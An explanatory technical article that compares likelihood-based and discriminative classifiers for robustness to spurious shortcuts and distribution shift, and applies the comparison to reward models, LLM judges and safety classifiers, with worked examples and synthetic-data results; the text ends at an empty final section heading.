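# Do generative models make more robust judges and reward models than discriminative ones?

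## What does "generative" mean for a classifier, a reward model and a judge?

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as "toxic" or "harmless" to an online comment. Statisticians sort classifiers into two families. A discriminative classifier learns how probable each label is, given the input. A generative classifier learns what the inputs under each label look like and uses that to infer the label. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) dates the comparison between the two to a 1975 analysis by the statistician Bradley Efron. For a long time, the comparison focused mostly on accuracy and on how many training examples each family needs.

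Recent comparisons of generative and discriminative classifiers also consider robustness. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue that generative classifiers rely less on misleading cues and so fail less when the data change. This would be useful to know because developers now use language models to grade, filter and monitor other language models, and these graders often receive inputs unlike their training data. Some of these graders are also called "generative", but in the unrelated sense that they write their verdicts as text.

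### Two routes to the same probability

A discriminative classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of the label y given the input x. It usually consists of a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, followed by a linear layer with one output per label. Both are trained together on the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p(y|x) for the correct label. This loss does not depend on how probable the text itself is.

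What statistics calls a generative classifier is easier to keep apart from other things under the name likelihood-based classifier. It learns p(x|y), the probability of the input given each label, and gets to the label through Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is the prior, meaning how common the label is before anyone looks at the input. The denominator p(x) has the same value whichever label is under consideration, so it cannot change which label comes out on top. Dropping it leaves the decision rule:

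predicted label = argmax over y of p(x|y) p(y)

In logarithms, the classifier picks the label with the largest log p(x|y) + log p(y).

A language model can supply the first term. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each from the ones before. Li and colleagues swap the token that normally opens a sequence for a special token that stands for the label, then train the model as usual on the text that follows. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of its token log-probabilities:

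log p(x|y) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, y)

To classify a new text, they run the model once for each label, with the label token placed before the text, and choose the label that makes the text most likely. For images, they use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. A single pass through this network doesn't give an exact likelihood, so they add random noise to the image many times and choose the label for which the network predicts that noise with the smallest error.

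If both families estimated their probabilities perfectly, they would agree on every input, because Bayes' rule is an identity. Any advantage in robustness must therefore come from differences in the errors they make with limited data and imperfect models.

There is also a hybrid. The joint probability of text and label factors in two ways:

log p(x, y) = log p(y) + log p(x|y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x)

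Training a language model on the label followed by the text gives the first factoring, which is the likelihood-based classifier. Training it on the text followed by the label gives the second. This label-last model predicts the label token in one pass. It also learns log p(x), but that term is the same for every label and so doesn't affect the decision. Kasa and colleagues call such models pseudo-generative, and they include masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden words, in the same class. For brevity, they then use "generative" for pseudo-generative models too, so readers need to check which kind of model produced a result described as generative.

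### Ten nats of evidence

Log-probabilities that use natural logarithms are measured in nats, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Suppose each token in a 200-token comment is on average 0.05 nats more likely under "toxic" than under "harmless". That is a difference of only about 5% in each token's probability, but over the whole comment it adds up to 10 nats, or a likelihood ratio of about 22,000 to 1.

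Suppose also that 1 comment in 1,000 is toxic. The prior log-odds are ln(0.001/0.999), or about −6.9. Adding the 10 nats gives 3.1, which converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−3.1), or about 96%. Length matters a good deal, because a comment half as long with the same lean per token would add only 5 nats, making the probability that it is toxic about 13%.

The calculation is the same wherever the 0.05 came from. Perhaps the toxic comments in the training data came mostly from one forum, with its own slang, spelling and punctuation. A friendly comment in the same style could then get its 10 nats towards "toxic" from style alone. Conversely, if an insult is worth 6 nats towards "toxic" and a formal style is worth 10 nats towards "harmless", an insult in formal prose is classified as harmless. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generative vs Discriminative?* that a model of p(x|y)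 has to capture every regularity that goes with the label, including style. To create such a case, they had a language model rewrite film reviews, mostly putting positive ones into Gen Z slang and negative ones into Shakespearean English.

Sums of many small terms may also be sensitive to numerical precision. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) ran trained classifiers at a lower precision without retraining them. About 1% of the labels from a likelihood-based classifier changed, and none from a discriminative one, though the two also differed in architecture.

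### Shortcuts, shifts and how to measure them

The forum's slang is an example of a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. An insult aimed at the reader is a core feature, which still predicts the label after the data change. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines the two formally by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. The distribution of the core part given the label, p(x_core|y), is the same in training and in use, while that of the spurious part, p(x_spurious|y), changes. A model that relies on the spurious part has learned a shortcut.

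Datasets for training and testing judges mark one response to a prompt as chosen and others as rejected. *UNMASK* (2026) lists surface patterns that are associated with one label or the other and could serve as shortcuts. In a safety dataset, responses with apologetic words had about 25 times the odds of being chosen. An apology often accompanies a proper refusal but does not make it proper, and the same apology is a fault in reply to a harmless request. In another dataset, responses of more than 300 words had about six times the odds of being rejected.

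Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. Commonly, the later data comes from a new domain. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, includes a tumour detection task in which the model is trained on tissue slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from another. In other cases, every group is present in training but the proportions change later. The example in *WILDS* is CivilComments, a set of online comments grouped by the demographics they mention. Some of these groups are rare in training, but a toxicity classifier should still work on them.

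The frequency of the labels can also change while the inputs under each label stay the same. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, give the example of a diagnostic model that moves to a hospital where the same disease is more or less common. Developers often cause this shift themselves. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points out that it arises whenever the training data over-represent a rare class. If the new frequencies are known, the shift is easy to correct by multiplying each label's probability by p_new(y)/p_old(y) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. A classifier trained on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments would put the 200-token comment at 99.995%, and correcting for a prior of 1 in 1,000 brings it back to 96%.

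That correction works for either family if the original probabilities were accurate, so a change in label frequency alone gives little reason to prefer one over the other. The other shifts are harder because they can alter p(x|y), which is what a likelihood-based classifier has learned. Such a classifier is therefore not guaranteed to perform better under these shifts than a discriminative one.

Two measures recur in the experiments. The first is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over groups formed by combining a label with a spurious feature. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land, with most birds on the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network with standard training reached 97.3% accuracy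 on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Averages can hide such failures because a model that gets 40% of a group wrong loses only 0.4 percentage points overall when that group makes up 1% of the data.

Effective robustness is accuracy on shifted data above what accuracy on the original data would predict. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, start from two hypothetical models. One falls from 80% on the original test to 75% on the shifted test, the other from 90% to 76%. The second is still ahead on the shifted test, but by one point after starting with a lead of ten. To separate robustness from plain accuracy, they fitted a curve β to the results of 78 ordinary image classifiers, so that β predicts the shifted accuracy from the original accuracy. A model's effective robustness is its height above the curve:

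ρ = accuracy_shifted − β(accuracy_original)

If the curve predicted 70% for the first model and 79% for the second (invented figures), their effective robustness ρ would be +5 and −3 points. A positive value is not enough to recommend a model, since a method can raise ρ while lowering accuracy on both tests.

### Reward models, judges, safety classifiers and monitors

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for the quality of the response. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how reward models are used to pick the best of several answers, filter training data, and supply the signal in reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. Reinforcement learning brings its own distribution shift. As the language model changes, its responses move further from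 those the reward model was trained on, so the reward model must extrapolate rather than interpolate, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) puts it.

An LLM judge is a language model instructed to evaluate something, often without extra training. It may return a grade, a preference between two answers or a written critique, and it can serve as a reward model once a program extracts a number from its text. A safety classifier decides whether a prompt or response breaks a content policy, so that the system can block it. A monitor watches another model's outputs or actions and raises an alarm for a person or another program to act on. Safety classifiers and monitors mostly look for something rare, which is why priors like 1 in 1,000 matter for them.

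Reward models usually learn from pairs. For a prompt q with a chosen response a⁺ and a rejected response a⁻, the Bradley–Terry loss is:

L = −ln σ( r(q, a⁺) − r(q, a⁻) )

where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns a difference in reward into a probability that the chosen response wins. When the two rewards are equal the loss is 0.69. When the chosen response leads by 2 it drops to 0.13, and when it trails by 2 it rises to 2.13. Only the difference counts, so adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing.

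The reward r can come from a language model in several ways. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, set out the two that differ least in their ingredients. A scalar reward model adds a linear layer to the language model and reads one number off its internal representation of the prompt and response. An implicit reward model needs no new layer. Its reward is

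r(q, a) = β ln [ π(a|q) / π_ref(a|q) ]

where π(a|q) is the probability that the model gives the response, π_ref is the same probability under a fixed reference model (normally the model before this training), and β is a constant. The notation in this literature invites a mistake, because papers on reward models usually write x for the prompt and y for the response. Their π(y|x) is then the likelihood of a response, whereas p(y|x) in a paper on classifiers is the probability of a label.

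A generative reward model gives its judgement as text. In the simplest version, a developer asks the language model whether a response is good and takes the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward. In the longer version, the model writes out its reasoning before giving its judgement, and some systems sample several judgements and take a majority vote.

| Model | What it models | Usual training loss | Cost per decision |
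|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | A score for a prompt and response | Bradley–Terry on pairs; sometimes cross-entropy on right/wrong labels or regression on ratings | One pass per response |
| Implicit reward model | Log-probability of the response relative to a reference model | Bradley–Terry on pairs | Two passes per response: trained model and reference model |
| Generative reward model, bare verdict | Probability of the verdict given the prompt and response | None for an off-the-shelf judge; otherwise cross-entropy on the verdict | One pass per response |
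| Generative reward model, verdict after reasoning | Probability of the reasoning, then of the verdict, given the prompt and response | None for an off-the-shelf judge; otherwise cross-entropy on written judgements, or reinforcement learning | One pass per response plus one step per token of reasoning, times the number of votes |
| Pseudo-generative classifier | Text, then the label given the text | Cross-entropy on text followed by label | One pass |
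| Likelihood-based classifier | Text given each label | Cross-entropy on label followed by text | One pass per label; many per label for diffusion models |

The implicit reward model is hard to classify. Its score is a log-likelihood ratio, much like the 10 nats of the toxic comment, which makes it similar to the likelihood-based classifiers. But its Bradley–Terry loss only pushes the ratio for the chosen response above the ratio for the rejected one, and doesn't train the model to fit the distribution of good responses. Liu and colleagues classify it as a "discriminative" reward model because it outputs only a number.

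### One word, two senses

A judge that answers "Yes" or "No" computes p(verdict | input), where the input is the prompt, the response and the question about them. This has the form p(y|x), so the judge is discriminative in the statistical sense, even though it generates its verdict as a token. Li and colleagues likewise describe the current practice in sentiment analysis, code completion and reasoning, where a language model samples an answer given a context, as a discriminative approach.

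Written reasoning does not move the judge across that line. If z stands for the reasoning, then:

p(verdict | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p(verdict | x, z)

Every term in this sum is conditioned on the input. Sampling several chains of reasoning and taking a vote approximates the sum. This may well give better verdicts, but it never estimates how probable the response would be if it were good, or if it were bad.

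A judge that was generative in the statistical sense would have to compare how likely a response is given each label, "good" or "bad". Its developer would train a language model on responses that follow a tag for one of these labels, and score a new response by log p(a | q, good) − log p(a | q, bad). None of the four reward models in the table works this way.

Evidence about one sense of "generative" does not automatically support the other. Liu and colleagues report that judges which write their verdicts typically beat scalar reward models on some reasoning tasks, but this is not evidence for classifying by Bayes' rule. Likewise, any protection that comes from modelling inputs is no reason to prefer a judge that writes its verdicts. Such a judge may inherit that protection from a language model that has learned to predict text in general, but a scalar reward model starts from the same kind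 of language model and would inherit it too.

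## Why might modelling the whole input protect against shortcuts?

Suppose half of all comments are toxic. Insults appear in 80% of toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones, forum slang appears in 90% of toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones, and the two occur independently within each label. A comment with slang but no insult is then toxic with probability (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 67%. With unlimited data and flexible enough models, discriminative and likelihood-based classifiers would both estimate this probability correctly. If slang later becomes equally common in toxic and harmless comments, the correct probability falls to 18%, but both classifiers would still estimate 67%.

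The main objection to the idea that likelihood-based classifiers avoid shortcuts is that the spurious feature carries information about the label in the training data. A perfect classifier, whether generative or discriminative, therefore uses it, unless the core feature determines the label by itself. If every toxic comment contained an insult and no harmless comment did, a spurious feature such as slang would add no information, and both perfect classifiers would ignore it. The remaining possible sources of a generative advantage are limited data, the course of training and assumptions built into the model.

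### Learning from fewer examples

The oldest argument is that generative classifiers need fewer training examples. They might therefore make better use of the examples that break a shortcut, such as waterbirds on land, which are often rare in training.

Efron (1975) compared logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a label probability, with normal discriminant analysis, which fits a Gaussian distribution to the inputs of each class and then applies Bayes' rule. When the data really were Gaussian, logistic regression typically needed 1.5 to 2 times as many examples to do equally well.

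Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, found a much larger gap by studying a simpler likelihood-based classifier, naive Bayes. It treats the features as independent of each other once the label is known, so the evidence from each feature simply adds up:

log [ p(T|x) / p(F|x) ] = log [ p(T) / p(F) ] + Σᵢ log [ p(xᵢ|T) / p(xᵢ|F) ]

where T and F are the two labels. With n yes-or-no features, training consists of counting how often each feature occurs under each label, which gives 2n frequencies. Ng and Jordan proved that, under certain conditions, naive Bayes comes close to its final error after a number of examples of order log n. Logistic regression needs a number of order n.

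The logarithm comes from estimating each frequency separately. The chance that one estimate is off by more than ε shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, so a modest increase in examples makes up for a large increase in the number of frequencies. When n is 100, about 450 examples per label are enough for a standard bound to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that all 2n estimates are within 0.1 of the truth. When n is 10,000, it takes about 680. Logistic regression has to choose all its weights jointly, and the same increase in n requires a hundred times as many examples for the corresponding guarantee.

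Accurate frequencies don't guarantee accurate predictions, because small errors in n terms can add up and change the sign of the sum. Ng and Jordan's result therefore also requires that the sum is rarely near zero. This is plausible if a fixed share of the features carry information about the label, since the expected sum then grows in proportion to n.

Naive Bayes reaches its final error faster than logistic regression, but that error is at least as high. In this setting both methods classify by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold. Given enough data, logistic regression finds the best weights for the task, while naive Bayes uses the weights that follow from its independence assumption, even if that assumption is false. Ng and Jordan therefore predicted that naive Bayes would do better on small training sets and logistic regression on large ones. Their results on 15 datasets mostly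 matched this prediction. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, but these were mainly small datasets.

In *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) extended the result to more than two labels. The original proof unrealistically assumed that logistic regression directly minimises the number of training errors, so they used the logistic loss that people minimise in practice. They then trained both methods on features from seven pretrained vision models, using two image datasets. Naive Bayes approached its own final error faster in all 14 settings, but the two regimes appeared in only 8, which is possible because a method can converge quickly and still have a higher error at every training size.

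Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, doubted that the two regimes are reliable. They repeated the 15 experiments and saw the pattern in 11, including all eight datasets with continuous features. When they let the likelihood-based classifier model correlations between features, the pattern appeared in only six of those eight. In simulations where the data matched its assumptions, the likelihood-based classifier did best at every training size tested. When the data departed strongly from those assumptions, logistic regression generally did better, especially with many examples. They concluded that the choice depends on whether one trusts the model of p(y|x) or the model of p(x, y) more.

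Their criticism matters for modern classifiers because most of the gain from n to log n comes from the independence assumption. Efron's Gaussian model also estimates how each pair of features varies together. Ng and Jordan point out that this estimate breaks down with fewer than about n examples, so Efron's method could not have learned much faster than logistic regression. A language model that predicts each token from all the earlier ones doesn't assume independence either, so the log n result isn't guaranteed to hold for it.

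The independence assumption doesn't protect well against shortcuts either. Suppose slang, odd spelling and missing punctuation always occur together because they come from the same forum, and each provides 2 nats of evidence for "toxic". All three together still provide only 2 nats, but naive Bayes adds them up to 6 because it treats them as independent. Logistic regression can learn to divide the 2 nats among them.

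This theory also doesn't establish robustness, because its theorems are about error on new data from the same distribution as the training data. If slang predicts the label in that distribution, a classifier that learns faster may learn to rely on slang sooner.

### A loss that does not run out

Li and colleagues base their explanation on what happens during training. With two labels, the gradient of the discriminative loss with respect to the model's log-odds has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The gradient from an example therefore has size 0.5 when the model is undecided and 0.01 when it is 99% sure of the right answer.

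Suppose 950 of 1,000 training comments fit the slang shortcut and 50 don't. At the start, when the model gives each correct label a probability of 50%, the loss gradients with respect to the logits have a total magnitude of 475 across the 950 comments. Once the model has learned the shortcut and is 99% sure of those comments, this total falls to 9.5. The comments still contain plenty of evidence about insults, but learning from it would reduce the loss very little. The 50 exceptions now contribute much more, about 49.5 in total, and a large network can fit them by memorising each one. It ends up with a low training loss but learns the core feature poorly.

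A likelihood-based classifier can't stop learning so early. Its loss on a 200-token comment is the sum of 200 prediction errors, and most of the words are still hard to predict even when the model knows that the comment is toxic and full of slang. To reduce the loss further, the model has to learn which insults are common in toxic comments, as well as which spellings are.

Li and colleagues tested this on CivilComments, with toxic comments about Black people as the minority group. They averaged the size of each example's gradient within the majority and minority groups, then divided by the majority average at the fifth pass through the data to allow comparison across architectures. In the discriminative model, the majority gradient quickly vanished, while the minority gradient started high and eventually decayed. In the likelihood-based classifier, the two groups' gradients stayed very similar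 and rose slightly during training.

The discriminative result supports the argument, since the loss flattens as predicted. The generative result is weaker evidence. Li and colleagues note that the gradient for a single example never reaches zero in a likelihood-based classifier, because some change to the model would always make that example more likely. When training has converged, these gradients remain but cancel out on average. The measurement would therefore look much the same even if the model had stopped learning anything about toxicity.

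Another experiment by Li and colleagues tests the explanation more directly. They trained a pseudo-generative model, which places the label after the comment, with the same architecture and number of parameters as the likelihood-based classifier. This model also has to predict every word, so it too always has some loss left to reduce. Yet its worst-group accuracy was only 35.4%, compared with 35.7% for a purely discriminative model and 61.4% for the likelihood-based classifier. They concluded that modelling text does not help merely by teaching the network better features in general.

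The result also narrows their argument, because it shows that a persistent learning signal is not enough. When the label comes first, the model uses it to predict every word, so it keeps learning how the words depend on the label. When the label comes last, the model learns to predict the words without it, and the part of the loss that connects the two can still flatten. This seems the most plausible version of the argument, though it rests on one dataset.

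Even in the likelihood-based classifier, most of the training signal is unrelated to the label. If the average loss per token is 3 nats and knowing the label reduces it by 0.05, less than 2% of the loss concerns the label. A small model may use up its capacity on grammar and topic. Kasa and colleagues trained text classifiers of several sizes from scratch, and their results are consistent with this. With one-layer networks, every method was close to chance on small training sets, and only the discriminative one kept improving as the data grew. With twelve layers, the likelihood-based classifier beat the discriminative one when data were scarce.

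A classifier that has learned the core feature may still rely more on shortcuts. Li and colleagues expect a likelihood-based classifier to give more weight to features that agree with the label more consistently. If two labels are equally common, a yes-or-no feature that matches the label 99% of the time provides 4.6 nats of evidence, and one that matches it 90% of the time provides 2.2. A 99% core feature therefore outweighs a single 90% shortcut. But three such shortcuts together provide 6.6 nats, so they outweigh the core feature if they are independent given the label and all point the other way. A single shortcut also outweighs the core feature if it matches the label more consistently. The protection thus depends on the core feature being the more consistent predictor in training, a condition that Li and colleagues varied in experiments on artificial data.

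### When the label causes the input

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, gave a reason to model inputs that does not depend on the amount of data. When someone writes a 7, their decision to write that digit causes the image. A handwritten-digit classifier infers the cause from its effect, which they call anticausal prediction.

Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the process that turns a cause into its effect contains no information about how often each cause occurs, so one can change without the other. If people start writing more 7s, their 7s still look the same, so p(x|y) is stable. But an ambiguous scrawl is now more likely to be a 7, so p(y|x) has changed. They therefore recommend modelling p(x|y) first and getting p(y|x) from Bayes' rule.

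The same assumption favours discriminative classifiers when the input causes the label, because p(y|x) then describes the causal process and should stay the same when the mix of inputs changes. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) also suggests that a model that predicts an effect from its cause should be robust to changed inputs. With limited data, the model may still fail on changed inputs because it may have learned a simple rule that fits only where training inputs were common.

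Even in the anticausal case, the argument has a serious weakness as protection against shortcuts. It covers only changes in how often each label occurs, which developers can correct for in either family. The forum's slang came from the forum rather than from toxicity, and the forum was also a source of the toxicity. Schölkopf and colleagues explicitly assume that there are no such hidden common causes. The shortcut fails when the slang spreads to friendly comments, because this changes p(x|y) itself, which they assume is stable.

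The direction of causation can also be hard to determine. In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) base it on the order in which the data were produced. A film reviewer forms an opinion before writing the review, so predicting sentiment from the text is anticausal. Intent classification can be causal or anticausal, because the intent causes the text if writers state it before they write, but the text causes the label if other people read the text and annotate its intent.

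Jin and colleagues checked the theory against more than 100 published results on semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled inputs to the training data, and about 30 on adapting models to new domains. The theory predicts that unlabelled inputs should help mainly in anticausal tasks and that adaptation should be easier in causal ones. The results were consistent with both. This supports the idea that causal direction matters for text, but the check did not compare likelihood-based and discriminative classifiers.

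If a user's harmful intent causes the wording of a request, the rule would favour modelling p(x|y) for safety classifiers. This is an inference from the work of Jin and colleagues, and it has two limits. First, if the training labels come from annotators who read the requests, the text causes the label and the rule favours modelling p(y|x) instead. CivilComments has labels of this kind, so causal direction is unlikely to explain the advantage that Li and colleagues found there. Second, people with harmful intent can change their wording once a classifier starts blocking them, whereas someone writing a 7 has no reason to disguise it.

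### When the response causes the preference

For reward models the causal order is clearer, because the response exists before a rater judges it. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) treat the prompt and the two responses as a treatment, in the sense of a medical trial, and the rater's preference as the outcome. The causal graph in *RRM* (2024) has the same direction, and the preference can depend both on how well a response meets the needs of the prompt and on artifacts such as length and formatting. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), relevant and spurious properties of the prompt and response also feed into the predicted reward.

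None of these papers uses its graph to choose between likelihood-based and discriminative reward models. But if the graphs are right, the stable quantity is p(preference | prompt, response), which is what an ordinary reward model learns. The causal argument for modelling p(x|y) then does not support a likelihood-based reward model and, if anything, favours a discriminative one.

When the mix of answers changes, it matters whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. Suppose raters approve of 90% of concise answers and 30% of rambling ones, and the language model at first writes equal numbers of each. Overall, 60% of answers are good, and good answers are six times as likely as bad ones to be concise. Later the language model drifts until 90% of its answers are rambling, and the share of good answers falls to 36%. The raters haven't changed, so a concise answer still has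 a 90% chance of approval. A developer who assumed that the label causes the input would keep the ratio of six and update the prior to 36%, which gives an estimate of 77%. For a rambling answer, the same mistake would give 14% instead of the correct 30%. Leaving the original probabilities unchanged gives the correct estimates for both generative and discriminative models.

Reward modelling can still use backward prediction. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) trains a decoder to predict the intention behind a prompt from the response alone, then trains the reward model using a score for how well the response matches that intention. The idea is that length or a stock opening gives little information about what the user asked, so it should contribute little to the score. The decoder works from effect to cause, since the prompt came before the response,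 but it is not a likelihood-based classifier because it models the prompt rather than the response.

Discriminative reward models can also be misled by hidden common causes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the people who write the prompts often judge the responses too. Medical experts, for example, ask more specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon and tend to prefer such answers. A reward model trained on their judgements could learn to favour jargon and then misjudge what other users want. Expertise is the hidden common cause here, like the forum in the toxicity example.

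They also show that estimating what raters would prefer requires data in which the relevant properties vary separately. If every correct response were also long and every incorrect one short, no analysis of the data could separate the value of correctness from that of length, whether it modelled p(y|x) or p(x|y). *RRM* addresses this by adding training examples designed to stop artifacts from predicting the preference.

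## What do small artificial datasets show?

With an artificial dataset, researchers can decide in advance how well each feature predicts the label and how many examples contradict the shortcut feature. Two groups used nearly the same setup to compare likelihood-based and discriminative classifiers and reached opposite conclusions. Li and colleagues found that the likelihood-based classifier almost ignores the shortcut, while Kasa and colleagues found that it relies on the shortcut more than a discriminative network does.

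### One core feature, one shortcut and many noise features

The label y is +1 or −1, and the two are equally common. In Li and colleagues' version, each input has d features of three kinds:

x_core = y plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

x_spu = yB with probability 0.9, and −yB otherwise

x_noise = d − 2 Gaussian values with mean 0 and variance σ²_noise, whatever the label

They set σ to 0.15 in the main comparison. The core feature then has the wrong sign only if it is more than 6.7 standard deviations from its mean, so a classifier using only this feature would make practically no errors. The spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of examples (the majority) and disagrees in the other 10% (the minority).

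Researchers have used small artificial datasets to study why discriminative classifiers fail. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) generated 3,000 examples with 100 core and 100 spurious features and trained logistic regression models of different sizes, giving the minority extra weight. Average error fell as the models grew, but worst-group error rose from a low of 28.5% in a small model to about 55% in the largest ones, where it levelled off. The large models fitted every training example but failed on new minority examples, which suggests that they relied on the spurious features for the majority and memorised the exceptions. When the majority and minority were equal in size, larger models no longer did worse.

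The core features in that dataset were very noisy, so a classifier could predict better by using the spurious ones as well. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why classifiers use a shortcut even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. They added a two-valued spurious feature to images of handwritten digits, trained a linear classifier to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and reversed the feature's correlation with the label at test time. Test accuracy fell as the correlation in training got stronger. However, the same kind of classifier does not need the shortcut when the data contain only one perfect core feature and one two-valued shortcut. Something else in the data must lead the classifier to use the shortcut, and the noise features in Li and colleagues' dataset can do this.

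### How logistic regression comes to use the shortcut

When a linear boundary separates the training examples perfectly, logistic regression can always reduce its loss by making its weights larger. The weights keep growing during training, but their direction approaches that of the max-margin solution, the boundary farthest from the nearest training examples. This solution is also the smallest set of weights that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

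A classifier can meet that requirement with small weights on the noise features. There are 1,024 of them, each with a variance of 0.36, so the noise in one example is a vector with a squared length of about 369, nearly at right angles to the noise in any other example. The classifier can therefore raise one example's score by giving a little weight to that example's noise, with hardly any effect on the other scores.

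To see how this affects the shortcut, suppose that the noise vectors are exactly at right angles, that the core feature is exactly +1 or −1, and that B is 1. The max-margin solution then minimises

a² + b² + (1/S) Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ)²

where a is the core weight, b is the spurious weight and S is the squared length of the noise. The score mᵢ is what example i gets from the core and spurious features alone, which is a + b in the majority and a − b in the minority. The last term is the price of memorising whatever those two features leave unexplained.

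A large S makes memorising easy. With 27 majority and 3 minority examples and S at 369, the shortcut gets 78% as much weight as the core feature, even though the core feature predicts the label perfectly. If the noise variance drops to 0.01, S falls to about 10, memorising becomes harder and the shortcut's relative weight falls to 39%. The calculation is simplified, but Li and colleagues also found in their experiments that larger noise features made it easier for a max-margin classifier to overfit.

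### Linear discriminant analysis

As their likelihood-based classifier, Li and colleagues chose linear discriminant analysis (LDA), the method that Efron compared with logistic regression. Its Gaussians for the two classes have separate means (μ₊ and μ₋) but share one covariance matrix Σ. The log-likelihood ratio between the classes is then a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, with weights

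w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

If the features are uncorrelated within each class, each feature's weight is the difference between its two class means divided by its within-class variance. A feature that varies little within a class gets a large weight. A noise feature has the same mean in both classes, so its weight goes to zero as the dataset grows.

Li and colleagues compared LDA and logistic regression with 1,026 features, a noise variance of 0.36 and between 16 and 4,096 training examples, repeating each run with 25 random seeds. The two were about equally accurate on test data like the training data. LDA was much better on the minority, with essentially no gap between minority and majority. It gave the shortcut almost no weight even with 16 examples, while logistic regression gave the shortcut significant weight until it had thousands of examples. Logistic regression also put more weight on the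 noise features.

The result at 16 examples needs some caution. With 1,026 features and only 16 examples, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so the formula for w doesn't work as written. Researchers can use a pseudo-inverse instead, or add a small constant to the diagonal to make the matrix invertible, but each fix adds its own assumptions. Li and colleagues don't specify which they used, so part of LDA's advantage on very small training sets could come from this choice rather than from modelling the inputs.

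When they raised σ from 0.15 to 0.6, LDA did consistently worse than logistic regression on both ordinary test data and the minority. They attribute this to the preference for consistent features that they expect likelihood-based classifiers to have.

### The weights by hand

One can check this explanation without simulation by assuming unlimited data, no noise features and B = 1. Neither paper does this calculation.

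The core feature has variance σ² within each class, and its class means are 2 apart, so its LDA weight is 2/σ². The spurious feature has a mean of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in one class and −0.8 in the other. Its variance within each class is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so its weight is 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4.

At σ = 0.15, the core weight is about 89. LDA still uses the shortcut, but in a minority example with label +1, the shortcut contributes only −4.4 nats, while the core feature contributes about +89. LDA misclassifies the example only if the core feature falls below 4.4/89 = 0.05, which is more than six standard deviations below its mean, so errors are negligible.

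At σ = 0.6, the core weight drops to 5.6 while the shortcut weight stays at 4.4. A minority example with label +1 now needs a core value above 0.8 to be classified correctly. Core values for these examples have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so about 37% are misclassified.

A classifier with perfect probabilities would also make some of these errors, because it too would use the shortcut. It would give the shortcut its true value of 2.2 nats and get about 16% of minority cases wrong. LDA gives the shortcut twice that value because it treats a feature with only two possible values as if it followed a bell curve. Under that curve, a value of −1 is far out in the tail for the label +1, but it actually occurs in one out of ten examples with that label.

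| Classifier at σ = 0.6, unlimited data | Core weight | Spurious weight | Majority errors | Minority errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 5.6 | 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Exact posterior | 5.6 | 2.2 | 1.0% | 16% | 2.5% |
| LDA | 5.6 | 4.4 | 0.1% | 37% | 3.8% |

Logistic regression would reach the exact posterior here, since the true log-odds are a weighted sum of the two features. The reversal that Li and colleagues observed therefore appears on both kinds of test, even with unlimited data and no noise. It comes from a wrong assumption about how the data are distributed. Ng and Jordan described this trade-off for naive Bayes, but here the false assumption also makes the classifier less robust.

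LDA overcounts more when the shortcut is stronger. For a feature that agrees with the label 60% of the time, LDA gives 0.42 nats instead of the correct 0.41. At 99%, it gives 49 nats instead of 4.6. A reliable core feature therefore matters most for LDA when the shortcut is strong. With the 90% shortcut, minority errors stay below 1% up to a σ of about 0.3, but above about 0.67 LDA gets most minority cases wrong.

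### Phase diagrams

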